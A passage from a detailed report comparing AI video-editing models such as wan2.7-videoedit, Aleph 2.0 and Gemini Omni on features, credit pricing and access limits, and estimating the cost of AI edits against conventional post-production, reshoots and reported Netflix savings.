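3. The user compares it with the original and tries again until it looks right.
4. Aleph 2.0 applies the change to the rest of the clip.

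Runway charges 5 to 20 credits for each attempt at the still, depending on the image model, and 28 credits for each second of video. Ten attempts with the cheapest image model cost 50 credits, while one eight-second video costs 224. A user who is particular about the sweater's collar can therefore correct it in the still for much less than it would cost to generate the whole clip again, as Wan2.7 requires.

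This is essentially how ByteDance made many of Bernini's training examples. The method suits aligned edits. A still cannot show motion, such as how a man should lift a spoon or how fast a camera should move, so Edit Studio has an optional text field for describing extra motion. Runway's example uses it to make fire spread through trees, though neither the original clip nor the edited frame contains fire.

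### Can the user choose which seconds to change?

With Aleph 2.0, users can drag two handles on the timeline to mark the part of a clip they want to edit, and Edit Studio charges only for that part. If a rival company's logo appears for two seconds in a 30-second advertisement, editing just those seconds uses 56 credits instead of 840.

Gemini Omni accepts times in the prompt, either in ordinary words ("After 3 seconds, a woman enters the scene") or as a list of time ranges with a description for each. These times specify when something should happen, but they do not guarantee that the rest of the video will stay unchanged.

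Alibaba added time-range editing after Wan2.7. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *Wan 3.0 有了自己的镜头美学* (2026) that Wan3.0 users can select the faulty interval and change only that part. The site later tested the feature in HappyWan on a realistic clip of a young man with a cat, with an instruction to replace a glass of iced water with a white ceramic mug and keep the movements and cuts unchanged. According to its review, *实测阿里 HappyWan，我终于体会到了 AI 拍大片的快乐* (2026), nothing changed outside the selected five seconds, and the man's grip, the reflections and the shadow on the table all suited the new mug. This is one successful edit in an enthusiastic launch-day review, and the reviewers judged it by eye.

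Wan2.7 users can get part of the same benefit by hand, using ordinary software to cut out the seconds that need changing and put them back after editing. The piece has to be at least two seconds long, and its first and last frames have to match the neighbouring footage, including the colours of things the user didn't ask to change. Starting and ending the piece at existing cuts in the video avoids most of the difficulty.

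These time controls don't mark an area within the frame. Neither Runway's guide nor Google's documentation describes a setting for a drawn mask, so the user still has to describe an object in words, such as "the third glass from the left", or, with Aleph 2.0, show it in the edited still. wan2.1-vace-plus is unusual in letting the user draw the boundary.

### What do the rivals charge?

Runway prices several editors in credits, which developers buy for one cent each. The table compares their costs for editing an eight-second clip without reference material, using Runway's November 2026 rates and excluding a Kling 4.0 discount that ended that month.

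| Editor | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.64 | $0.88 |
| Kling 4.0 Flash | $1.01 | Not sold |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | $1.04 (standard) | $1.36 (pro) |
| Kling 4.0 | $1.51 | $2.26 |
| Aleph 2.0 | $2.24 | $2.24 |
| Seedance 2.5 | $3.60 | $8.16 |

Part of the price difference comes from how each service charges for the source video. Kling 4.0 costs 9.4 credits per second of output at 720p and the same per second of input, so an edit costs twice the output rate. Seedance 2.5 adds half its output rate for input video, and Gemini Omni adds one credit per second. Runway lists the same rate for Aleph 2.0 at every resolution up to 1080p, with no extra charge for the source.

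Reference videos can raise the price too. If a Kling 4.0 user adds a ten-second clip to show a camera movement, the input grows from 8 to 18 seconds and the 720p edit costs $2.45 instead of $1.51. Seedance 2.5 also charges for reference video, but not for reference images or audio.

Gemini Omni is the cheapest by a wide margin. Google cut its price by 30% with version 1.2, to $0.07 per second of video at 720p. Three attempts at the eight-second edit would cost less than one with Aleph 2.0, and a draft of the same edit at 360p costs 24 cents. Whether Gemini Omni is the best value depends on how often its edits succeed, and the tests that included Wan2.7 did not include it.

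Runway also sells Grok Imagine 1.5 at $0.16 per second in 720p and $0.29 in 1080p, plus a cent for each image or audio reference. Seedance 2.0 costs $0.30 per second in 720p and $0.40 in 1080p, which is less than half the newer version's 1080p price.

### Who can use them?

All the editors in the table are available as paid services, but some have restrictions on location or content.

Google has the strictest limits on editing. Under the version 1.1 documentation, people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK cannot edit or extend videos that they upload, and can edit only clips that the model generated. Google also refuses to edit images of "certain recognizable people". It adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to every video, whereas Wan2.7's visible watermark is optional.

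Where Google allows editing, developers can use the API, and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan can use the Gemini app. According to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026), people without a subscription can try some of the features in Flow and Google Vids, two of the company's video apps. The 15-second limit applies to editing as well as generation, according to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026).

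Runway offers Aleph 2.0 through a desktop browser on all its paid plans and sells it separately to developers. Cloudflare's documentation shows a setting that relaxes the filter for public figures, so at least some developers can edit footage of politicians or celebrities. *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* (温, 2026) reports that Kuaishou opened the Kling 4.0 API on 21 October, six days after the model's release, and said it would gradually extend access to businesses and developers worldwide.

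### One request in three editors

Suppose the advertiser with the soup commercial has an eight-second shot of the cook. It wants him to say the soup is ready in five minutes instead of ten, and it wants the camera to move slowly from a medium shot to a close-up of his face. Everything else should stay the same.

**wan2.7-videoedit** can accept this request as stated. Eight seconds is within its limit, one instruction can contain both changes, and Alibaba has sample edits for both dialogue and camera work. The advertiser has to set the audio to "auto" so that the model can replace the line. The edit may still fail, because each change is difficult alone and the close-up enlarges the mouth that the model has to synchronise with the new speech. The advertiser might compare the result with a version in which the model changes only the line and ordinary software enlarges the picture, which would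 lose some sharpness.

**Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash** can make the camera move, provided the advertiser is outside the European countries where Google blocks uploads. The clip is short enough, and a prompt such as "Slowly move in to a close-up. Keep everything else the same" follows Google's advice. Gemini can't add the new spoken line unless Google has lifted the ban on voice editing since version 1.1. If the ban remains, a second editor would have to change the speech in Gemini's output, and that extra pass could damage the video.

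**Aleph 2.0** can accept the clip, but Runway's guide doesn't cover the close-up or the new spoken line. Edit Studio is meant to preserve the composition of the still, which works against a close-up. The advertiser could experiment with two unadvertised approaches: describing the camera movement in the field for extra motion, or using the API to attach the original frame at the start and a close-up at the end. The new line would have to come from a separate visual dubbing tool.

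If the advertiser instead wanted to change the cook's apron and remove a logo, the ranking might well be different. Aleph 2.0 would let the advertiser approve the apron in a still image first, and Gemini Omni would cost the least.

### Which of Alibaba's own models is the better choice?

Alibaba now has several models that can edit video as Wan2.7 does. HappyHorse 1.0 dates from the same month as Wan2.7. In *CoVEBench*, it was better at preservation, while Wan2.7 was better at following instructions. HappyHorse therefore seems the better choice for delicate changes to footage that has to stay recognisable, such as removing a cable from behind an actor. Runway sells HappyHorse 1.0 at $0.15 per second in 720p and $0.30 in 1080p.

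Alibaba opened Wan3.0, a more general replacement, for public testing on 6 August 2026 and formally launched it on 24 August. 第一财经 (2026), in *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测*, reported that it could change a video's picture, plot and spoken lines. It led Artificial Analysis's video editing ranking that month. The list price is 0.6 yuan per second at 720P and 1.2 yuan at 1080P, and 电脑商情在线's *阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0* (2026) reported a 30% discount for the first month after the launch. Its main weakness may be sound. 第一财经 noted that sound quality and the accuracy of written text still needed work, and 爱范儿 found that background noise did not always seem to come from the space in the picture.

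HappyWan, which Alibaba released on 8 December, keeps Wan3.0's standard prices and allows up to 70 reference files. The site 爱范儿 used all 70 to make a 45-second trailer in which a traveller passes through ten worlds. Her face and pocket watch stayed consistent, but some transitions looked rushed. In another clip, the small characters on a set of chess pieces were partly garbled. Both clips test generation, so they give only a rough idea of how well HappyWan preserves real footage.

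Alibaba charges the same rate for input and output video when HappyWan's standard version makes an edit. Editing an eight-second 720P clip would cost 9.6 yuan (about $1.40). The better Prime version costs 50% more for new clips, but for edits Alibaba charges 40% less for Prime's input than for its output. The same edit would cost about 11.5 yuan, only 20% more than with the standard version, so Prime's extra cost is easier to justify for editing than for generation.

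Alibaba does not appear to have withdrawn wan2.7-videoedit after these launches. The reports on Wan3.0 and HappyWan do not mention a withdrawal, and Alibaba kept developing the model for some time, raising the number of reference images from three to four after the April release. But when Alibaba recommended the model, it compared it with wan2.1-vace-plus, not with anything newer. For a project starting in December 2026, Wan3.0 or HappyWan is probably the better first choice, especially if only a few seconds of a clip need changing. wan2.7-videoedit still makes sense for people who have already built software around it or need its setting for keeping the original sound.

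## What does an edit cost compared with conventional post-production?

Alibaba charges only about $3 to edit a ten-second clip at 1080P. In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud didn't say what traditional post-production costs or how much Wan2.7-Video would save. A fair comparison must also count failed takes, people's time, and what the user would have done without the tool.

### What does Alibaba charge?

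Alibaba Cloud lists a price for each billable second, meaning each second of source or output video that it charges for:

| Region | 720P | 1080P |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.6 yuan | 1 yuan |
| Singapore | 0.73 yuan | 1.10 yuan |
| Tokyo (as listed) | 0.086 yuan | 0.143 yuan |

Because Alibaba Cloud charges for both the source and the output, the cost of one take is:

price × (source seconds + output seconds)

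A ten-second 1080P edit in Beijing therefore has 20 billable seconds and costs 20 yuan, or about $2.90. The sample edit in Alibaba Cloud's manual, which changes a girl's clothes, has 10.04 billable seconds and costs 6.02 yuan at the Beijing price for 720P.

| Length of clip | Billable seconds | Beijing, 720P | Beijing, 1080P | Singapore, 1080P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 | 6 yuan | 10 yuan | 11 yuan |
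| 10 seconds | 20 | 12 yuan | 20 yuan | 22 yuan |
| 1 minute, in six pieces | 120 | 72 yuan | 120 yuan | 132 yuan |

Reference images and requests that end in an error are free. But if the editor puts the sweater on the wrong person, the request still counts as successful and the user has to pay.

Users who need only four seconds of a ten-second clip are better off cutting it before uploading, which makes eight billable seconds, four for the input and four for the output. The duration setting would also shorten the output to four seconds, but Alibaba might still charge for all ten seconds of the source, for a total of 14.

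The Tokyo prices are almost certainly in dollars, although the catalogue labels them as yuan. The Beijing prices are 6.98 times the Tokyo ones at both resolutions, which is close to the number of yuan in a dollar. Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-t2v*, the catalogue page for the text-to-video model, lists the same Beijing prices as the editor's page, 0.6 and 1 yuan, and gives those prices for Tokyo too. A budget that took the editor's Tokyo figures as yuan would put a ten-second 1080P edit at less than 3 yuan instead of 20, which is almost certainly too low.

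Alibaba probably sets its Singapore prices in dollars as well, because the unrounded figures, 0.733924 and 1.100886 yuan, are exactly $0.10 and $0.15 at a single exchange rate. The reseller WaveSpeedAI lists the same two per-second prices on its page *Alibaba Wan 2.7 Video Edit*. It lists $1.50 for ten seconds at 1080p. That is half of Alibaba's $3.00 for a ten-second edit, unless WaveSpeedAI's "duration" means source and output together.

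At $0.15 per billable second, an eight-second edit costs $2.40, slightly more than with Aleph 2.0 and nearly three times as much as with Gemini Omni. The calculations below use this price because it is easy to compare with American wages.

### Failed takes and people's time

Most users will need more than one take for some of their clips, and somebody has to write the instructions and check the results. The full cost is:

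cost per usable clip = price × (source + output seconds) ÷ share of usable takes + hourly pay × hours worked

If a quarter of takes are usable, each usable clip needs four takes on average. Alibaba has not published the actual share of usable takes. The 57% union accuracy in *CoVEBench* is not a substitute, because it counts individual changes rather than whole clips and does not measure whether the rest of the video is preserved.

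The table shows a range of assumed shares for a ten-second clip at 1080P. The other assumptions are that an editor earns the median American wage of about $34 an hour, spends half an hour preparing the clip and putting it back into the video, and spends six minutes on each take checking it and rewording the instruction.

| Share of usable takes | Average takes | Alibaba's fee | Labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
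| 80% | 1.25 | $3.75 | $21 | $25 |
| 50% | 2 | $6 | $24 | $30 |
| 25% | 4 | $12 | $31 | $43 |
| 10% | 10 | $30 | $51 | $81 |
| 5% | 20 | $60 | $85 | $145 |

Labour costs more than the model in every row. If Alibaba made the model free, a clip with a 50% share would still cost $24, down from $30.

These are averages, and an unlucky user will pay more. If 25% of takes succeed, there is a 32% chance that the first four all fail, and a user needs about eight for a 90% chance of at least one success. Some edits may also be beyond the model, and more takes would only add to the cost, so it makes sense to set a limit in advance, such as ten takes, before trying another method.

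Repairs can raise the cost of an edit much more than failed takes do. Suppose the new sweater is right but the wall behind the actor has changed. Restoring the original wall requires a mask that follows the actor through all 300 frames of the output. If this takes an effects artist four hours at the median wage of $49 an hour, the repair costs $196, which is more than the total in any row of the table.

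### What does conventional work cost?

Wages give a minimum cost for jobs that are mostly labour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Film and Video Editors and Camera Operators* gives median annual pay for several film occupations in 2024. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1014.00* gives 2025 pay for special effects artists. The hourly figures for the first four occupations are based on 2,080 working hours a year.

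| Occupation | Annual pay | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Film and video editors | $70,980 | $34 |
| Camera operators | $68,810 | $33 |
| Broadcast, sound and video technicians | $56,600 | $27 |
| Producers and directors | $83,480 | $40 |
| Special effects artists and animators | $102,030 | $49 |

A tenth of editors earn less than about $19 an hour and a tenth earn more than $70. These figures exclude self-employed people, who hold 29% of the jobs in editing and in camera work. A client normally pays more than the wage because a studio also has to cover software, premises, taxes and profit.

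Visual effects companies often charge by the shot. *Visual Effects*, the price list of a small studio called UP-IM, has three levels for a shot of 5 to 30 seconds: $600 to $900 for low complexity, $2,200 to $4,400 for medium, and $5,000 or more for high. At the median effects wage, the low price would pay for 12 to 18 hours of work and the medium price for 45 to 90.

The averages for feature films are much higher. Webb's *The Indie VFX Revolution Is in Full Swing* (2025) reports that the Japanese film *Godzilla Minus One* had 610 effects shots and a total budget of $15 million. Its effects cost less than $24,600 per shot on average, because the budget also covered actors, sets and cameras. Vitrina's *VFX Cost Guide 2026* repeats estimates of $46,000 per shot for *Alice in Wonderland* and $62,500 for *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The second estimate is a reported effects budget of $250 million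 divided by 4,000 shots.

The roughly 20,000-fold difference between Alibaba's $3 and the $62,500 figure is meaningless because much of *Avatar*'s budget paid for digital characters and an invented world that have to stay consistent for three hours. UP-IM's lower two levels are a better cost comparison for the kinds of edit that Alibaba demonstrates.

The cost of **a reshoot day** depends mostly on the size of the crew. Eight hours' pay for a director, a camera operator and a sound technician comes to about $800. A crew of 20 at the same average pay would cost about $5,400. Actors, locations, equipment, travel and food are extra, and someone then has to edit the new footage.

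Re-recording a line (ADR) might take a sound technician and an editor an hour each, which would cost $61 in wages, plus the actor's fee and booth hire. An hour or two of colour work would cost $34 to $68 at an editor's median wage, although an experienced colourist in a specialist studio would charge more.

### Removing an object, changing a costume, changing a line

The table applies these figures to three tasks. The working hours and the choice of UP-IM's price levels are rough assumptions because every shot is different.

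| Edit | Conventional method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an object, still camera | An editor covers it with a patch in 1 to 2 hours | $34–68 |
| Remove an object, moving camera | An effects studio rebuilds the background | $600–4,400 |
| Change a jacket's colour | Colour work for 1 to 2 hours | $34–68 |
| Replace a jacket with another | An effects studio adds a digital one | $2,200 or more |
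| Change a line, mouth out of sight | The actor re-records it | $61, plus actor and booth |
| Change a line, mouth in view | Three people reshoot it in a day | $800, plus actor, location and equipment |

With wan2.7-videoedit, each of these would cost $30 if half the takes were usable and $145 if only one in 20 were. Depending on the alternative, using the model could therefore save thousands of dollars or cost more.

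**Removing an object.** If the camera is still and nobody walks past, an editor can remove a bin from the background of a shot by copying a piece of clean wall over it. If this takes one hour, wan2.7-videoedit is cheaper only if at least 38% of its takes are usable. If it takes two hours, at least 13% must be usable.

With a moving camera, the patch has to follow the wall's perspective and pass behind anyone who crosses it. If a studio charges $600 for this, wan2.7-videoedit would be cheaper even if only one take in 90 were usable, which leaves plenty of room for failures and some repair work. Automatic fill tools in ordinary editing software reduce the saving, because they can already do some of these removals without a studio.

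Changing the colour of a costume is often cheap conventionally. A colourist can select a jacket and change its hue while leaving the folds, buttons and actor's face exactly as the camera recorded them. Using wan2.7-videoedit has little benefit here because it regenerates the whole picture.

To change an actor's jacket, an effects studio has to build a digital garment, make it move with his body, light it to match the room, and hide it wherever his arms pass in front. Using wan2.7-videoedit instead could save more than nine-tenths of the cost of a single shot, even if the edit cost $145.

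If the actor wears the jacket throughout a scene, the producer can compare the edits with a reshoot. The $5,400 in wages for a crew of 20 would pay for about 125 ten-second clips at $43 each, or nearly 21 minutes of video. At $145 each, it would pay for 37 clips, or about six minutes. A reshoot looks better as the number of clips grows. Each new AI-edited clip also has to match the ones already finished, so fewer takes are usable, while a reshoot would show the same real jacket in every shot.

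**Changing a line.** The advertiser who wants the cook to say "five minutes" instead of "ten" may not need AI or a reshoot. If the commercial already has a close-up of the soup, the actor can re-record the line and the editor can show the soup while he speaks. The advertiser gets a real performance for $61 in wages, plus the cost of the actor and the booth.

When the audience has to see the actor's face, wan2.7-videoedit could save most of the cost of a reshoot, but this is the least certain of the estimates. The two published tests of the editor did not cover speech, so nobody outside Alibaba knows whether half of the new lines sound right or only one in 20. The actor may also want a fee for agreeing to the new line, and that fee could easily be more than the rest of the edit costs.

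### Would the result pass a professional check?

The estimates above count a take as usable if the client would accept it, but clients' standards vary widely. Someone posting a clip to a phone app may accept anything that looks right at first viewing. Broadcasters and streaming services set technical requirements for the file and usually have people or software check it for faults, so they could reject the same take.

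| Professional work often needs | wan2.7-videoedit returns | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4K resolution | At most 1080p | Enlarging the shot, with some loss of sharpness |
| 24 or 25 frames per second | 30 | Frame-rate conversion |
| A lightly compressed file | An H.264 MP4 | Less room for later colour work |
| Separate layers | One flat picture | A new take or a mask for each small correction |
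| An exact copy of the approved version | A similar result at best | Checking everything again |
| Shots of any length | Up to 10 seconds | Matching and joining the pieces |

**Resolution and frame rate.** Netflix generally requires 4K for its original series, while many broadcasters still accept 1080p. A ten-second film shot has 240 frames at 24 frames per second, but the edited version has 300, at 30 frames per second. If Wan2.7-Video adds the extra 60 by repeating frames, software can remove the duplicates. If it generates movement at the new rate, software has to drop frames unevenly or blend them to return to 24, which can make a smooth camera move stutter. Alibaba does not say which method the model uses. Alibaba's HappyHorse editor produces 24 frames per second, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation and editing*, so it would avoid the problem in a film.

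Professional video files usually store at least 1,024 levels each of red, green and blue, while most MP4 files for the web store 256. That is enough for viewing, but if a colourist brightens a dark sky, for example, the steps between levels can become visible as bands. Alibaba does not state how many levels Wan2.7-Video's output has. If it has 256, it would be safer to correct the colour before the edit than after it.

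Layers affect the cost of revisions. An effects artist replacing an actor's jacket normally keeps the jacket, its shadow and the background on separate layers until the end. If the director wants a lighter shadow, the artist can adjust that layer in perhaps half an hour, for about $25. wan2.7-videoedit returns only the finished video, without layers, so the same change requires either making a mask by hand or generating another round of takes.

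Another round of notes can also undo work the director has approved, even with the same seed. Suppose the director likes six details of a shot and each has an independent 90% chance of surviving a new take. All six would survive only 53% of the time. A project with several rounds could therefore use far more takes than the first version did.

Preservation errors are the hardest of these problems to price. A slightly altered wall may not matter in an online clip, but in a drama it may not match the next shot, which shows the same wall in the original footage. Small changes to a lead actor's face could make a shot unusable even if the requested edit is perfect. Checking for such changes may take longer than the six minutes per take assumed above.

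### What savings have productions reported?

The best-known figures come from Netflix and concern its own tools, not Wan2.7. Chmielewski and Richwine reported for Reuters in 2025 that the Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta* had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. The creative team made the sequence with Eyeline Studios, a production group within Netflix. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that the work was "10 times faster" than with traditional effects.

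That figure measures time, and only for one sequence. Sarandos gave no cost, saying only that the conventional version would not have been feasible on the show's budget. Netflix therefore gained a scene it would otherwise have left out, but this was not a cost saving.

A year later Sarandos gave a figure for cost, saying that AI-enhanced footage in the five-part series *The American Experiment* was made "twice as fast and at half the cost" (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). This is more useful evidence because it covers 17 minutes instead of a single sequence. The speedup is also much smaller than the earlier one. Sarandos did not give the amount in dollars or explain how Netflix had estimated what the same work would have cost conventionally.

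A rough calculation suggests that nearly all of the other half of the money went to people and other production work. Seventeen minutes is 102 ten-second clips. At Wan2.7's price, one take of each would cost $306, and ten takes of each $3,060. Netflix has not published what its tools cost to run, so this assumes a roughly similar cost, in which case a cheaper model would hardly have reduced the remaining expense.

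Netflix also told shareholders that its partners had used generative AI in 300 titles in the first half of 2026, mostly in post-production. Examples included crowds, opening shots that establish a setting, and historical battles. Gerut reports that without AI, some productions would have had to cut back important shots for lack of money or time. As with *El Eternauta*, the number of titles shows that productions find the tools useful, but it doesn't measure how much they save.

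Sarandos expects Netflix to spend most of the savings on more programmes. Its content spending could reach $20 billion in 2026, up from $17.1 billion in 2025, so viewers may see more effects without any production becoming cheaper. Netflix has also had to invest in the technology, and in March 2026 it bought InterPositive, the actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, reportedly for up to $600 million. Sarandos said in July that it was still "early days" for results from that purchase.

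All of these figures come from an executive who was speaking to investors and had an obvious reason to emphasise success. They are believable, but they describe a company with its own effects studio and specialist staff. A small producer who sends clips to Alibaba could do better or worse.

### The case for large savings in short online video

The wan2.7-videoedit model is much better suited to short phone videos than to television. Ten seconds is long for a shot in this format, 1080p is usually enough, and the platform compresses the file again anyway. The person who makes the edit often also decides whether it is good enough, so there are no rounds of feedback.

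Suppose a shop has a five-second clip of a lamp and wants to show it in ten different rooms. Each edit is billed as ten seconds, so generating all ten once costs $15 at 1080P. If half the takes are usable, the total is $30. At UP-IM's lowest price, ten shots would cost $6,000. The shop also doesn't have to borrow ten rooms or carry the lamp between them.

However, few shops would have paid $6,000. Most would have filmed the lamp in one room, or carried it to two or three. So the realistic saving is an afternoon's work, and the main benefit is having ten videos instead of one. Netflix described the same kind of gain for the collapsing building, on a much larger budget.

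Labour still matters when there are many clips. Chinese short dramas, for example, are serials with episodes of a minute or two. Restyling every shot in a series of 80 episodes, each 90 seconds long, would mean editing 720 ten-second pieces. At Beijing's 1080P price, one take of each piece would cost 14,400 yuan in total, and four takes would cost 57,600 yuan, or about $8,300.

With the working times assumed earlier, the same job takes 648 hours, or 16 weeks for one full-time editor. The producer could save some of this time by changing only the shots that need it, or by checking background scenes more quickly. Working at 720P would reduce the fee to 34,560 yuan but would not save the editor any time.

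The savings are probably largest for someone who needs a few difficult edits, has no effects staff, and can accept small faults. Removing a crane from a moving shot might cost a travel blogger $43 instead of $600, or $12 if they don't count their own time.

### Why the savings shrink in film and television

In a film or drama, generating the new picture is only part of the work. People also have to plan the shot, match it to the shots around it, review it, correct it, and prepare the final file. If a $5,000 effects shot included $2,000 of work that wan2.7-videoedit could replace, the saving would be at most 40%, even if the model did that work perfectly and for free. An extra $500 of checking and repairs would reduce the saving to 30%.

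Professional productions also lose more when an edit fails late. An online creator can drop the idea and post the original clip, but a television producer may already have a broadcast date and a scene that does not work without the edit, and then has to pay an effects studio for a rush job. Anyone planning a shot around the AI editor would be wise to reserve the budget for a conventional version until the edit has passed every check.

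However, television has more to save, because a reshoot with a full crew costs thousands of dollars in wages alone and a drama can have hundreds of effects shots. If the *American Experiment* figure is accurate, a large company with high standards can halve the cost of some footage. But documentary footage may be easier than drama, and Netflix could develop its tools and working methods together. A production that uses wan2.7-videoedit gets neither layers nor 4K output.

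An AI edit may be more useful at an earlier stage, as a preview for the director. In Vitrina's *VFX Budget Breakdown in 2026*, the effects veteran Joseph Bell blames most budget overruns on directors who ask for more once they see the edited scenes, and less on the difficulty of the shots. The guide recommends reserving at least 15% to 20% of the effects budget for such requests. A rough AI edit could show the director a snowy version of a street for a few dollars before the production spends thousands on the final effect. Compression, flat pictures and small errors would matter much less because the audience would never see the preview.
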